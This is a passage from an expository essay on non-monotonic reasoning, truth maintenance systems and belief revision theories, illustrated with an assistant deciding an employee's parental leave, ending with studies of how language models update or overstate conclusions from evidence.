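1. Stage 0 contains "Dana is an employee", which is the default's precondition.
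2. E does not contain "Dana lacks a year's service", so the default applies, and stage 1 contains "Dana has a year's service".
3. The policy then yields "Dana gets parental leave" at stage 2.

Nothing else follows except logical consequences of these claims, so the stages reproduce the guess and E is an extension.

If we add the fact that Dana started last month, it follows that Dana lacks a year's service. Every extension must contain the consequences of the facts, so the default is blocked, and the only extension contains "Dana does not get parental leave". A guess that kept the old conclusions alongside the new fact would fail the check. It would contain "Dana lacks a year's service", so the default could not apply, and the stages would never produce "Dana has a year's service".

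Logicians call this kind of reasoning non-monotonic, meaning that extra information can remove conclusions as well as add them. Ordinary entailment is monotonic, since anything that follows from a knowledge base still follows when the knowledge base grows. Closed-world reasoning is non-monotonic too. In an example from Brachman and Levesque (2005), a database containing only p yields the conclusion ¬q, which no longer follows when someone adds q.

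To apply a default properly, a program must try to deduce contrary information, not just look for an explicit entry. Reiter gives the example of a travel system that assumes a customer's home town is Palo Alto unless it can deduce another. If the system also has a rule that people live where their employer is located, it must try that rule before using the default. Likewise, the personnel database may not state that Dana lacks a year's service but may contain a start date that implies it. The search for a deduction may never end, because in general no procedure can decide whether a fact is derivable. Mason's *A Beginner's Guide to Belief Revision and Truth Maintenance Systems* (1992) therefore counts a fact as known only if it is already in the fact base.

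The assistant in the opening example assumed, without saying so, that Dana has a year's service. A system with a default rule records the same assumption where anyone can inspect it, and withdraws it when given Dana's start date.

### Claims that support only themselves

A default needs a precondition, and contrary evidence overrides it. Some sets of rules, however, seem to let a claim support itself without a precondition or any check against contrary evidence. The simplest is the single rule "p if p", which is satisfied whether or not p is asserted but gives no reason to assert it.

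Such loops can arise by accident when two records are each derived from the other. Suppose a personnel system marks employees as having a year's service if they are on the leave roll, and puts them on the leave roll if they are marked as having a year's service. If Dana is listed in both records, the records agree, but each entry is justified by the other. This is the same problem as coherent testimony without initial credibility, in a form that a program can detect.

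Beck (2017), in *Reviewing Justification-based Truth Maintenance Systems from a Logic Programming Perspective*, separates two requirements on a set of accepted claims. The set is closed if it contains the conclusion of every rule whose conditions it meets. It is founded if we can list its members so that each one follows by some rule from earlier ones. Given the rule "p if p", the set {p} is closed but not founded, since p would have to appear before itself. The two personnel records are not founded either, because each would have to appear before the other.

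Requiring a rule for every accepted claim is too weak, because a claim can then support itself. Clark's completion reads the rules for each claim as "if and only if", so a claim is true exactly when one of its rules applies. The textbook section *Complete Knowledge Assumption* shows that this gives every claim a unique truth value when the rules contain no loops. But if the only rule for p is "p if p", the completion is p ↔ p, which holds whether p is true or false, so p can still be accepted.

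Stable-model semantics, which Michael Gelfond and Vladimir Lifschitz introduced in 1988, excludes it. The method applies to rules that may contain "not", meaning "there is no way to derive". To test a candidate set M:

1. Delete every rule that contains "not q" for some q in M.
2. Delete the remaining "not" conditions, since M satisfies them.
3. Start with nothing and apply the simplified rules until they add no more claims.
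4. Accept M as a stable model only if the result is exactly M.

Suppose the only rule is "p if p" and the candidate is {p}. The rule has no "not" to remove. Starting from the empty set, we can't apply the rule because p is not there yet, so the result is the empty set and {p} is not stable. The empty candidate is stable because it matches that result. The two personnel records that support each other in a loop are excluded for the same reason. If a start date of eighteen months ago independently established the year's service, both records would belong to the stable model.

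The same test accepts the default about Dana, written as "Dana has a year's service if Dana is an employee and not (Dana lacks a year's service)". In one candidate, Dana is an employee, has a year's service and gets leave. This candidate doesn't contain "Dana lacks a year's service", so step 2 removes that condition and leaves "Dana has a year's service if Dana is an employee". The rules then rebuild the whole candidate from the fact that Dana is an employee. A conclusion in a stable model can therefore depend on the absence of contrary information, but not on itself.

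In a related account of logic programs, Allen Van Gelder, Kenneth Ross and John Schlipf used unfounded sets to identify unsupported claims directly. Relative to an assignment of truth values, a set U of claims is unfounded if every rule for every member of U either has a condition that is false under the assignment or requires a member of U, possibly the same claim, to be true first. If the only rule for p is "p if p", then {p} is unfounded and p counts as false. The claims in the two personnel records also form an unfounded set, because each one's only rule requires the other. A set that satisfies all the rules is a stable model exactly when none of its members belongs to an unfounded set.

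### Beliefs about one's own beliefs

Autoepistemic logic, which Robert Moore developed in the 1980s, allows premises about what the reasoner believes, with Lp meaning "I believe p". The default about Dana could take the form "if Dana is an employee and I do not believe that Dana lacks a year's service, then Dana has a year's service".

The self-supporting case is Lp → p, "if I believe p, then p". Moore requires a belief set T to contain exactly what follows from the premises together with an accurate report of T itself, which includes Lq for every q in T and ¬Lq for every q outside it. Two belief sets meet this requirement:

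- If T contains p, the report includes Lp. The premise Lp → p then yields p, so p belongs in T.
- If T does not contain p, the report includes ¬Lp. The premise then has a false condition and yields nothing, so p stays out.

Suppose a reasoner adopts the premise "if I believe that Dana has a year's service, then Dana has it". The reasoner may hold that belief or not, and both of the resulting belief sets are grounded in the premise under Moore's definition.

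Kurt Konolige found this notion too weak in 1988 and proposed stricter ones. One of them, moderate groundedness, compares belief sets by their claims about the world, ignoring beliefs about beliefs. It rules out a set if a fully self-aware reasoner could satisfy the premises while holding only some of the set's claims about the world. For Lp → p, it rules out the set that contains p, because a reasoner can satisfy the premise without believing p.

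However, moderate groundedness can permit the self-supporting belief when another premise is added. Let q be "Dana's request needs a manual review", and add ¬Lp → q, "if I do not believe that Dana has a year's service, the request needs a manual review". One belief set now contains p but not q, and the other contains q but not p. Neither set of claims about the world includes the other, so both belief sets are moderately grounded, even though p in the first is still supported only by the belief in p.

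Konolige's strong groundedness rules this out by requiring, roughly, that the reasoner derive p before using Lp. Only the set containing q remains, and the request goes to review. Konolige showed that strongly grounded belief sets correspond to the extensions of Reiter's default logic, where a default's precondition must also appear at an earlier stage.

### Doyle's truth maintenance system

These definitions specify which sets of conclusions are acceptable. A working program also has to change its conclusions as information arrives, preferably without starting again each time. Jon Doyle's 1979 truth maintenance system does this by storing the justification for each belief. A separate reasoning program sends the system every new conclusion and the reasons for it.

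The system represents each claim as a node and marks it IN if the claim currently has acceptable support and OUT if it doesn't. A support-list justification has an in-list and an out-list. It is valid when every node in its in-list is IN and every node in its out-list is OUT. A premise's justification is always valid because both lists are empty. A node is an assumption if the justification supporting it has anything in its out-list, because the node then depends on the absence of other information.

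For Dana, the network could look like this:

| Node | In-list | Out-list | At first | After the start date arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The leave policy | empty | empty | IN | IN |
| 2. Dana is an employee | empty | empty | IN | IN |
| 3. Dana started last month | no justification at first | no justification at first | OUT | IN |
| 4. Dana lacks a year's service | 3 | empty | OUT | IN |
| 5. Dana has a year's service | 2 | 4 | IN | OUT |
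| 6. Dana gets parental leave | 1, 5 | empty | IN | OUT |

When the system receives the start date, node 3 becomes a premise and goes IN, which gives node 4 a valid justification and brings it IN too. Node 5 then goes OUT because node 4 is in its out-list, and node 6 goes OUT because it needs node 5. The system keeps the justifications for nodes 5 and 6 while they are invalid. If the personnel department finds that the date belonged to another Dana and withdraws it, nodes 3 and 4 go OUT and nodes 5 and 6 come back IN without having to be derived again. If the department instead discovers that Dana is a contractor and withdraws node 2, nodes 5 and 6 go OUT for lack of support.

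OUT means that the system has no valid justification for the claim, not that the claim is false. The negation, "Dana lacks a year's service", has its own node. Mason notes that Doyle's system can mark a claim and its negation both IN or both OUT, and that the reasoning program has to detect any conflict. The four combinations of IN and OUT for a claim and its negation match Belnap's four values, with both OUT corresponding to None.

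Doyle also barred circular support, which takes some care to enforce when a premise is withdrawn. Suppose someone adds the rule that anyone who gets leave must have a year's service, which gives node 5 a second justification with node 6 in its in-list, and then withdraws node 2. If the system only checked whether each node still had a valid justification, nodes 5 and 6 would justify each other and both would stay IN.

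Beck, who turned Doyle's informal description into explicit procedures, shows how the system avoids this. It first finds every node whose status might depend on the change and marks them all unknown. It then marks a node IN if one of its justifications is already valid, and OUT if all of them have failed. In the example, nodes 5 and 6 remain unknown because the status of each depends on the other. The system then marks an unresolved node IN only if every node in the in-list of one of its justifications is already IN. Neither node meets this condition, so the system marks both OUT.

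The stored reasons also help when the reasoning program reports a contradiction. *Belief Revision and Truth Maintenance Systems* (Shapiro, 1998) describes a database in which the 101st assertion added reveals a contradiction. Without recorded reasons, a program might retract the 100th assertion, then the 99th, and so on until the contradiction disappeared, although most of these assertions had nothing to do with it. With recorded reasons, it can trace the contradiction to the assumptions behind it and withdraw one of those, but the records do not show which one to withdraw. According to Mason, Doyle's system chooses arbitrarily, and Shapiro describes a later system that shows the candidates to the user.

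### De Kleer's assumption-based version

Doyle's system works with one set of beliefs at a time. To determine what would follow if Dana's recorded start date were wrong, it has to withdraw the date and update every affected node. In 1986 Johan de Kleer published a version that tags each conclusion with the assumptions it depends on, so a program can compare several possibilities at once.

Suppose there are two ways to reach "Dana gets parental leave". One relies on assumption A, that Dana has a year's service. The other relies on assumption B, that an email approving Dana's leave is genuine. The tag on the conclusion is

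{{A}, {B}},

which means that A alone is enough and so is B alone. If a longer argument also reached the conclusion from A and another assumption D, the system would discard {A, D}, because {A} is already sufficient. Only minimal sets remain.

To tag a conclusion with several premises, the system merges one assumption set from each premise's tag, in every possible combination. Suppose "Dana's team needs cover in March" follows from the claim about leave and assumption C, that Dana would take the leave in March. Its tag is {{A, C}, {B, C}}. A premise that needs no assumptions has the tag {{}}, which contains only the empty set, while a claim that the system can't derive under any assumptions has the empty tag {}.

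Now the personnel file arrives and shows that Dana started last month. If the system treats the accuracy of the file as another assumption, F, then "Dana does not get parental leave" has the tag {{F}}. A and F can't both be true, and if the policy has no exceptions, B and F can't both be true either. The system records {A, F} and {B, F} as "nogoods", combinations that lead to contradiction, and excludes any larger set that contains one of them. It keeps the other tags. A manager can still find out what follows if the file is wrong by checking which tags contain a set of assumptions the manager accepts.

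If the department then confirms the date, F stops being an assumption. The nogoods shrink to {A} and {B}, and the system removes every set that contains A or B. This leaves the tags on "Dana gets parental leave" and "Dana's team needs cover in March" empty.

Accepting or dropping an assumption therefore takes little computation, but maintaining the tags can take a lot, because n assumptions have 2ⁿ possible combinations, or more than a million for twenty assumptions. Mason built a signal-interpretation program on de Kleer's design and found that it "ran like a snail" and spent most of its time on dependency records. The program ran satisfactorily after the team simplified those records. Mason concludes that the design suits finding all or most of a problem's solutions but wastes effort when one is enough.

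The two designs also differ in the explanations they provide. Doyle's justifications show each step from the policy and Dana's job to the conclusion about leave, whereas de Kleer's tags list the assumptions behind it directly. Shapiro says that assumption-based systems don't record the intermediate claims, but Mason says they store justifications as well. The tag may be more useful to an employee who wants to know what could overturn the answer. On its own, the tag {{A}} means "Dana gets parental leave, assuming a year's service".

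### What people still have to supply

All of these systems depend on someone choosing the defaults. From the same facts about Dana, the closed-world assumption can produce "no leave" and the default rule can produce "leave". Logic determines what follows from each choice and when to withdraw it, but the company has to decide which to use, and it might reasonably consider the consequences of a wrong answer as well as how many employees have a year's service.

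People must also encode the facts in a form that the rules can use. If the database holds a start date but no rule connects start dates to length of service, the date does not block the default and the assistant keeps granting leave. A truth maintenance system also does not check the reasoning it records. Shapiro points out that no logical principle connects a claim to its justifications in Doyle's design, so if the reasoning program supplies a bad argument from true premises, the system will mark the conclusion IN. The system can still show where the conclusion came from. Doyle defended this practice in 1992 against the coherence theory of belief revision, and researchers now try to reproduce it for the reasoning of language models.

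Even well-encoded rules may allow more than one outcome. Suppose Dana works in the call centre, where most of the staff are recent starters, and the company adds a second default that call-centre staff are assumed to lack a year's service unless there is information to the contrary. Each default blocks the other. One extension contains "Dana has a year's service", so Dana gets leave, and the other contains the opposite, so Dana is refused it. Both extensions are founded. A cautious program would accept only what both extensions contain, which leaves Dana's service undetermined. Another option is to apply the more specific rule, here the call-centre default, but somebody has to choose that policy too and write it down.

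Some rules allow no stable outcome. If x is left out, the rule "x if not x" puts it in, but putting it in removes the only reason for it. Beck shows that Doyle's procedure can mark x IN and record x as its own support, the kind of circular support the system was supposed to prevent. Similar loops can make the procedure run forever. Checking in advance whether a network has any acceptable outcome is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast on every network.

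## Whether to keep a belief after its support is lost

Suppose the assistant finds a personnel file that shows three years' service for Dana, and concludes that Dana gets parental leave. Months later the personnel department discovers that the file belongs to another employee called Dana. This does not contradict the conclusion, since the first Dana may also have three years' service, but the assistant has lost its only reason to believe the conclusion.

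Philosophers and computer scientists have given two main answers to whether a reasoner should drop a belief that has lost its support. On the foundations theory, a reasoner should hold a belief only while it has a satisfactory justification. In *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*, Doyle (1992) states more exactly that each derived belief needs at least one non-circular argument from basic beliefs, and that the reasoner should drop the belief when the last such argument fails. On the coherence theory, a reasoner may keep a belief that fits its other beliefs, whatever the belief's origin, until it has a positive reason to give the belief up. The coherence theory is about changing beliefs, so someone could accept it and still deny that agreement between worthless witnesses proves anything.

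Doyle's truth maintenance system follows the foundations theory. When the file is no longer accepted as evidence, "Dana has a year's service" and the conclusion about leave both become OUT (no longer believed), unless another source, such as the payroll system, independently supports the year's service.

### Harman's argument from forgotten reasons

Gilbert Harman's *Change in View* (1986) defends the coherence theory by appealing to the limits of human memory. According to Feldman's (1989) review, Harman holds that people generally can't remember their original justifications and shouldn't try to, because that would clutter their minds. If they had to abandon every belief whose justification they had lost, as the foundations theory requires, they would have to abandon most of what they believe. Harman takes this to refute the theory.

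Harman instead proposes a principle of positive undermining, under which one should stop believing something for lack of good reasons only when one positively believes that one's reasons for it were no good. Forgetting the reasons is not enough. If the company deleted Dana's file in a routine clear-out, the deletion would give no reason to doubt the file, so on Harman's principle the assistant could go on believing what it had read there.

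Feldman objects that Harman has overlooked a third possibility, in which a new justification replaces the lost one. Feldman could not remember how he had learned that Mario Cuomo was governor of New York. But he knew that his beliefs about prominent politicians were generally right, and that nobody had corrected him lately when he mentioned the governor. This gave him a present justification for the belief. By contrast, he thinks he would be unjustified in believing that it would be sunny for next Sunday's picnic if he had neither a forecast nor any such indirect reason to trust the belief, even if nothing had undermined it.

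The picnic is a good counterexample to what McGrath calls epistemic conservatism, the view that a belief has some justification merely because someone still holds it. Feldman's alternative also applies to the deleted file. If the assistant's stored conclusions came from checked records and have rarely turned out wrong, that history is some evidence for what it has stored about Dana.

### The debriefing experiments

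Harman also appealed to psychology. In *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975) reported two experiments with 60 female high school students and 144 female undergraduates. The participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, supposedly as a test of social sensitivity and empathy. According to Greenspan and Loftus (2022), the experimenters then gave participants invented results, telling them at random that they had done better than the average student, worse, or about the same.

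Afterwards the experimenters explained that they had fixed the scores in advance and that the scores meant nothing. Participants then predicted how well they would do on the task in future and rated their ability. Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, report that participants understood and accepted the explanation, but the fake scores still heavily influenced their answers. In the second experiment, observers who watched a participant receive the score and then the explanation also kept their first impressions. A longer debriefing, which described this tendency to keep discredited impressions, generally corrected the participants' mistaken views of themselves.

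Anderson and colleagues found the same pattern in beliefs unrelated to the participants' own abilities. Most of the 70 Stanford undergraduates in their first experiment read invented case histories of one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter. The successful firefighter took more risks than the unsuccessful one in the version given to half of these students, and fewer in the version given to the rest. The students explained in writing why risk-taking and success were related, and two thirds of them then learned that the experimenters had made up the evidence. All of them predicted how often good and bad firefighters would pick the risky option on new test questions.

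Without a debriefing, students who had seen the risk-taker succeed expected good firefighters to choose the risky option 41.8 percentage points more often than bad ones. Those who had seen the opposite expected good firefighters to choose it 10.9 points less often. After a debriefing, these differences shrank to 31.7 and 5.5 points, so about 70% of the gap between the groups survived. Anderson and colleagues suggested that the explanations were partly responsible. Once someone has worked out why bold people might make good firefighters, the explanation makes the claim seem likely even without the cases that prompted it.

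Harman thinks such results indicate that people do not keep track of which beliefs depend on which, and so cannot tell when news about the evidence undermines a belief. The foundations theory would then require people to keep track of something they don't. But this seems to imply that the participants were rational to keep their beliefs, while most of us would agree with Anderson and colleagues that a belief should return to its starting point once all the evidence for it has proved worthless.

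Godden (2012), in *Rethinking the debriefing paradigm*, argues that the participants are irrational under the coherence theory as well as the foundations theory. A debriefing is a case of positive undermining, because people who learn that their scores were random have a positive reason to think that their grounds were no good. Under the coherence theory, they should then stop believing.

I find nothing in Harman's principle that would block this reply, provided that people know their belief came from the score.

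 Participants who heard their scores minutes earlier presumably do know this. An assistant that stored "Dana has a year's service" and threw away the reference to the file does not, and for it the two theories give different answers:

| What happens to Dana's file | Foundations theory | Harman's coherence theory |
|---|---|---|
| The company deletes it, and nobody doubts that it was right | Drop the belief, unless something else now supports it | Keep the belief |
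| It proves to be another Dana's, and the assistant knows it relied on the file | Drop the belief, unless something else supports it | Drop the belief |
| It proves to be another Dana's, but the assistant has no record of relying on it | Drop the belief, unless something else supports it | Keep the belief |

The last row is awkward for the coherence theory, because the assistant would keep granting leave based on a stranger's file even after learning whose file it was. Harman can excuse a person for this because human memory is limited. The excuse is much weaker for a database, where a reference to the file takes up a few bytes.

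### The AGM theory

The best-known formal theory of belief revision stores no justifications at all. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published it in 1985, and it takes its name, AGM, from their initials. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* explains, the theory represents a reasoner's beliefs as a set B of sentences that already includes everything B entails. It has three operations:

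- Expansion, B + p, adds p and whatever then follows, and removes nothing.
- Contraction, B ÷ p, removes p, along with enough other sentences that the rest no longer entail p.
- Revision, B * p, adds p and removes whatever would make the result inconsistent.

Revision combines the other two. To accept p, the reasoner first gives up its negation and then adds p:

B * p = (B ÷ ¬p) + p.

Contraction should remove as little as possible, but this rule rarely determines what to remove. A reasoner who has to give up "Dana is an employee and Dana has a year's service" could drop either half. AGM therefore uses a ranking of sentences called epistemic entrenchment. The reasoner gives up the less entrenched half, or both if they are equally entrenched.

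Since B doesn't include the sources of beliefs, AGM can restore beliefs that should stay lost. Suppose you read in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, and then learn that the book is a novel. You stop believing that she had any children. Later a reliable source tells you that she had a child. AGM's Recovery postulate requires that removing a belief and adding it again restores everything lost when it was removed, so you must again believe that she had both a son and a daughter. The encyclopedia treats this as a counterexample to Recovery, which seems right.

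### Gärdenfors and Doyle on the cost of reasons

Gärdenfors defended the coherence theory in 1990 partly by arguing that keeping track of the sources of beliefs takes a lot of effort and is seldom worthwhile, because people rarely have to withdraw a justification. He also thought that entrenchment could largely replace recorded reasons. His example was Oscar, who wears a hat when it rains, but the same reasoning applies to Dana's file.

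Let r be "the file is our Dana's" and s be "Dana has a year's service". The assistant believes r, s and r → s, and now has to give up r. Logically, r is equivalent to the conjunction of two weaker claims:

- r ∨ s, or "if the file isn't Dana's, Dana has a year's service anyway";
- r ∨ ¬s, or "if the file isn't Dana's, Dana lacks a year's service".

The assistant must give up at least one of them. If r ∨ s is more entrenched, the assistant keeps it, and because r ∨ s and r → s together entail s, it also keeps the belief about Dana's service. Otherwise, it gives up r ∨ s and must also give up s, because s entails r ∨ s. The ranking of two rather odd sentences therefore determines whether the belief depended on the file.

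Doyle replies that Gärdenfors never estimated the computation involved. If no justification depends on the absence of other information, the time needed to update a truth maintenance system grows at worst with the cube of the number of beliefs involved, so doubling the number multiplies the time by at most about eight. With default assumptions, the time can grow exponentially, but so can the time needed to revise beliefs by a fixed entrenchment ranking.

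A fixed ranking wouldn't be enough anyway. When payroll confirms Dana's service, r ∨ s has to move up, because Dana's service no longer depends on the file. Doyle had no exact figure for how much work such updates take, but he argued that if the ranking captures everything in the reasons, keeping it current should take roughly as much work as keeping the reasons current. It also seems easier to tell a system "payroll confirms this" than to work out where a list of disjunctions should go in the ranking.

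Inferring reasons from the ranking also causes problems. Gärdenfors adopts Wolfgang Spohn's definition, under which one belief is a reason for another if giving up the first means giving up the second. Doyle points out that this works only for a belief with a single reason. If the file and payroll each independently show a year's service, giving up either one doesn't require giving up the belief that the employee has served a year, so neither counts as a reason for it.

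Doyle also shows how to reproduce Harman's conservatism inside a truth maintenance system. Each new belief gets an extra justification whose in-list is empty and whose out-list contains "someone has directly challenged this belief". The belief then stays IN until a challenge arrives, even if its original justification is lost. A system that records reasons also does not have to act on them every time. Doyle had helped design one that used them only when convenient, and he concludes that the two approaches differ much less than their defenders suppose.

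That seems right about the formal machinery, but the extra justification doesn't help with the last row of the table. Someone still has to notice that a discovery about a file challenges a belief about Dana, and the easiest way is to look up which beliefs came from the file.

### Pollock's objection

John Pollock's main complaint against AGM was that belief revision has to take arguments into account. In *Belief Revision and Epistemology*, Pollock and Gillies distinguish two ways to defeat an argument. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion is false, such as a contract showing that Dana started last month. An undercutting defeater attacks the link between the premises and the conclusion. For example, learning that red lights are shining on an object undercuts the inference from its looking red to its being red, but it is no reason to think the object isn't red, since red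 things also look red under red light. The news about Dana's file is also an undercutting defeater, since it gives no reason to think that Dana has less than a year's service.

When a new sentence is consistent with B, AGM requires the reasoner to add it without removing anything. Suppose B contains the claims about Dana's service and leave but nothing about whose file it was. The news about the file is then consistent with B, so the assistant must keep both claims. Pollock and Gillies conclude that consistency is the wrong test, because it rules out rebutting defeaters but not undercutting ones. A reasoner can safely keep old beliefs if the new information provides neither kind of defeater for the arguments behind them.

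A defender of AGM could answer that B should have included "the file is our Dana's" from the start. The assistant could then contract B by that sentence, and a suitable ranking would remove the rest. But choosing that ranking requires looking at the argument from the file, which is the information Pollock says a theory of revision needs.

The same set of beliefs can call for different revisions depending on how the reasoner came to hold them. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs independently. Bob infers the second from the first, because he believes that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it. When they learn that the party opposes the subsidy, Abe still expects Smith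 to vote for it, while Bob now expects her not to. One way to represent this difference is to store only each person's independently held beliefs, called a belief base, and drop derived beliefs when the base no longer entails them.

Pollock and Gillies want to store all of a reasoner's arguments, including those it has rejected. Suppose Jones says that Smith is a liar and Smith says that Jones is a liar, and we trust them equally. We should believe neither accusation. If Smith then tells us that it is raining, we shouldn't take Smith's word for it, even though we don't believe that Smith is a liar. A list of our beliefs would leave out the unresolved accusation that makes us hesitate. They propose to represent a reasoner's state as a graph of these arguments and the defeat relations between them, and to revise it by adding whole arguments instead of single sentences.

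### Do language models revise at the right times?

A language model in a long conversation has no such graph, although the earlier messages usually remain in its prompt. *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models' stated conclusions follow the evidence as it accumulates. In puzzles with a fixed list of possible answers, the model must either work out a hidden rule about triples of numbers or find the fault in an electrical circuit. After each new piece of evidence, the model lists every answer that is still possible, and a program computes the correct list for comparison.

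Suppose the possible rules include "the numbers ascend" and "the sum is greater than 10", and the model learns that 3, 8, 1 obeys the hidden rule. That excludes the first rule and leaves the second. If a later message corrects the label to show that the triple breaks the rule, the second rule is excluded and the first becomes possible again, unless other evidence excludes it. As with Dana's file, the model has to withdraw a conclusion, here that the first rule is false, because it has lost its support.

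Xu and colleagues measured three kinds of failure. A model fails to stay if its list goes wrong when new evidence is redundant, fails to update if it gets the list wrong after a correction, and fails to isolate if irrelevant remarks spoil a list it otherwise gets right. The results for Qwen3.5-9B on the number puzzles were:

| Version of the model | Failed to stay | Failed to update | Failed to isolate |
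|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 47.0% | 60.0% | 83.7% |
| With instructions for tracking the evidence | 49.0% | 69.0% | 81.4% |
| Trained on number puzzles | 6.0% | 8.0% | 18.6% |
| Trained on circuit puzzles | 31.0% | 34.0% | 41.9% |

An older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, failed 97% to 99% of the items in every category for both kinds of puzzle. This measure is stricter than an ordinary error rate, because a puzzle counts as failed if the model gets any of several attempts wrong. Still, the unaided models clearly made both of the mistakes at issue between the two theories. They gave up conclusions the evidence still supported and kept others after a correction had removed their basis.

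Telling the newer model to recheck every possibility and restore those a correction had reopened made it update worse on the number puzzles. Training worked much better. Xu and colleagues rewarded each answer by how much its list overlapped with the correct one, and the improvement carried over to the other kind of puzzle. The training also made the models better at ignoring irrelevant remarks, although it included none.

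The later a correction came after the faulty evidence, the less reliably unaided models updated. When asked to rank all the possible answers, the models often left those that a correction had made possible again near the bottom. This resembles the results of the debriefing experiments, though the cause may be quite different. Among irrelevant remarks, appeals to authority that contradicted the evidence did the most damage.

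Both models in the detailed tests are small, so their failure rates are a poor guide to the strongest current systems. In a pilot with 135 number puzzles containing irrelevant remarks, the larger models GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5-Plus also made substantial errors. The puzzles also specify exactly what counts as evidence, which a personnel office does not. If someone writes to the assistant "I run the personnel department, and that file is definitely Dana's", the message could be a correction it should accept or pressure it should ignore. Xu and colleagues warn that a model that filters out too much may stop responding to legitimate corrections.

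## How language models turn gaps in the evidence into assertions

A language model can misjudge a claim even when the evidence stays the same. Suppose the evidence consists of the leave policy and Dana's employment, which leave the claim "Dana gets parental leave" undetermined. An assistant may treat the claim as entailed and tell Dana to book the leave, or treat it as contradicted and turn Dana down because the records don't show a year of service. Researchers have measured both kinds of mistake, though mostly in small models or models that have newer successors.

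### Treating an undetermined claim as entailed

The most direct evidence comes from the contract study by Wang and colleagues. They began with ContractNLI, a dataset that Koreeda and Manning built in 2021 from 607 real confidentiality agreements. Each item pairs contract text with a claim labelled as entailed, contradicted or neutral (undetermined). In language research, such labels usually record what people would infer from a text, which may be more than strictly follows from it. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) calls this "entailment by democracy". People use background knowledge when they read a contract, so a model that matches their labels may be making the same unstated assumptions.

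Wang and colleagues therefore relabelled 400 items by hand under the strict definitions. They changed 109 labels, 89 of them to neutral, and 71 of those 89 had been "entailed". For some of the relabelled claims, they also wrote a variant that the contract text entails or contradicts, which brought the dataset to 610 items. However, the published label totals (153 entailed, 52 contradicted and 295 neutral) add up to only 500. Wang and colleagues also report that always guessing the most common label would be right 48% of the time. Since 295 is 48% of 610, the neutral count is probably right and the other two are too low.

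One clause shows how strict the new labels are. It applies to everything one party discloses to the other, however that party discloses or records it. The claim is that confidential information may include information conveyed verbally. The obvious candidate for a counterexample, where the clause is true but the claim is false, is a situation in which speaking doesn't count as disclosing information. Wang and colleagues label the claim neutral because they treat the link between speaking and disclosing as an unstated assumption. They label their variant, that confidential information may include recorded information, "entailed" because the clause explicitly mentions recording.

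Many readers will object that telling someone a secret simply is a way of disclosing it. If ordinary meanings stay fixed, as they did when Greg's mother's brother's son counted as Greg's cousin, the claim about verbal information looks entailed after all. The annotators had trouble with this boundary too. Two of them agreed on 81.0% of the labels, and most of their disagreements were between "entailed" and "neutral". A logician settled those cases. Their Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce, was 0.627. The formula is

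κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

and working backwards from the published figures gives a chance agreement of about 49%. The annotators therefore got a little under two thirds of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Some of the "errors" that follow must be cases on which careful people would also differ.

A less debatable example comes from the annotators' guidelines, which warn that "the provider may terminate the agreement" does not entail that the provider must give notice first, even if notice is usual. An annotator who assumed that notice was required would be making the same mistake as the assistant when it assumes that Dana has a year's service.

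Wang and colleagues tested five models, all of which now have successors. With the simplest prompt, each model received the annotators' guidelines, including the instruction to rely only on the contract text, and chose a label directly. The first two columns of figures show each model's mistakes on neutral claims with this prompt, as a share of all items. The other columns compare its accuracy with this prompt to that of two methods based on logical formulas.

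| Model | Neutral claims called entailed | Neutral claims called contradicted | Accuracy: direct answer | Accuracy: model judges formulas | Accuracy: Z3 judges formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.3% | 10.5% | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12.1% | 4.9% | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 17.4% | 7.8% | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 25.9% | 4.2% | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% |
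| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.4% | 4.9% | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% |

The 12% to 30% in the first column of figures understates the problem because it is a share of all items, and only about 48% of those were neutral. Llama called roughly 63% of the neutral claims entailed, and DeepSeek, which had the lowest rate, did so with a quarter of them. Every model made the opposite mistake less often, calling an entailed claim neutral on 1.3% to 9.8% of all items, though the dataset also contains fewer entailed claims.

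A more elaborate prompt made all five models less accurate, and they labelled more neutral claims as entailed. For Llama, these errors rose from 30.4% to 42.9% of all items. The prompt took the model through picking out the relevant clauses, matching up terms and translating the text into logic, but the model still had to give a label directly. One likely reason for the decline is that the prompt also included an instruction to write out the assumptions behind the contract, which could encourage the model to supply the missing premise.

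### Why the highest score did not show faithful reasoning

For the two methods based on formulas, the model first translates the contract text and the claim into first-order logic, a formal language for stating which things have which properties. The evidence about Dana would become

∀x (leave(x) ↔ employee(x) ∧ service(x)), employee(dana).

Z3, a widely used solver, determines whether a set of formulas can all be true together. It checks these formulas once with leave(dana) added and once with ¬leave(dana). Each set can be true, so the verdict is neutral.

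In one method, Z3 runs these checks. In the other, the model predicts the solver's results from the same formulas. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 83.0% with its predictions, compared with 74.5% for Z3 and 63.1% for its own direct answers, so Claude may seem to have been better than the solver at reasoning about formulas.

The problem with this reading is that any verdict Z3 returns is correct about the formulas it receives. If the model gives a different result for the same formulas, it is wrong about them, even when its label matches the annotators'. Suppose the claim follows from a condition in the contract that the translation leaves out. Z3 correctly reports that the formulas neither entail nor contradict the claim, and the scoring counts this as a mistake. The model still has the contract in its prompt, so it answers "entailed" and gets the point, although the formulas it was supposed to evaluate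 don't entail the claim.

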